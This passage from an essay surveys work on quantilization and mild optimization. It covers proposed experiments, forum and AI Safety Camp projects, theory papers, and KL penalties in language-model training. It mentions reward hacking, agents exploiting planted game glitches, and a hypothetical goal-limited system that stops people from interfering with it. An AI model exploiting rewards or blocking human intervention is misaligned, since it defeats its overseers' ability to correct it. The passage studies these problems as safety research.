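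- penalizing a system for displaying more intelligence than its task needs
- building Atari-like games with exploitable glitches, to see which methods score well without using them
- extending quantilization to settings where a base distribution is hard to specify

Carey's altered games and the later grid games with built-in exploits come close to the second suggestion. There has been no obvious progress on the first, perhaps because nobody has a good measure of how hard a system is optimizing.

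Much of the later work on quantilizers appeared as forum posts. LessWrong's page on quantilization lists 19, nine of them from 2023 and 2024. The first of those nine, Jeremy Gillen's "Soft optimization makes the value target bigger", appeared in January 2023 and discusses setting q from the proxy's measured reliability. Gillen and four others then worked on a project at AI Safety Camp, where small teams spend a few months on a safety question, and reported in June. LessWrong's broader list on mild optimization also includes SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig on agents that aim for a set level of success instead of a maximum. His group published its formal framework in April 2024.

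Kolb took part in the 2023 camp project, and his 2025 proposal grew out of it. He wanted two or three teammates to compare a capped-reward quantilizer with standard KL-regularized training, using either games with planted exploits or small language models. He says the main downside is that participants might spend their time better elsewhere. The plan was for a master's student and a few volunteers, which suggests how small the field is.

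Some people who know mild optimization well have given up on it. One forum critic calls it a recognized dead end, arguing that the trouble comes from conflicting goals, not from maximizing. For a system whose goal is to make only a few trillion paperclips, the surest plan might still be to stop people from interfering. A quantilizer with a human base distribution is less likely to choose such a plan, because people rarely attempt it, but this protection depends on the quality of the base distribution.

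Theoretical work on limits to optimization has continued with *Take Goodhart Seriously: Principled Limit on General-Purpose AI Optimization* (2025) and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which the UK AI Security Institute helped to fund. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models an agent with a roughly correct goal that starts from an initial distribution over states of the world and shifts probability according to a number k, its optimizing power. The definition is deliberately general, to allow for different ways of concentrating probability. Quantilizing and exponential tilting both look like special cases, with k growing as q shrinks in the first and as β shrinks in the second.

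Most experiments now come from researchers who study reward hacking in language models and rarely use the word "quantilizer". They usually use a KL penalty, whose place in current commercial practice is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were reinforcement learning agents with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive base model. Several open recipes have since dropped the penalty. The developers of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 kept a reference model and described it as an aid to training. It is unclear whether any leading laboratory in 2026 treats distance from a reference model as a safety measure.
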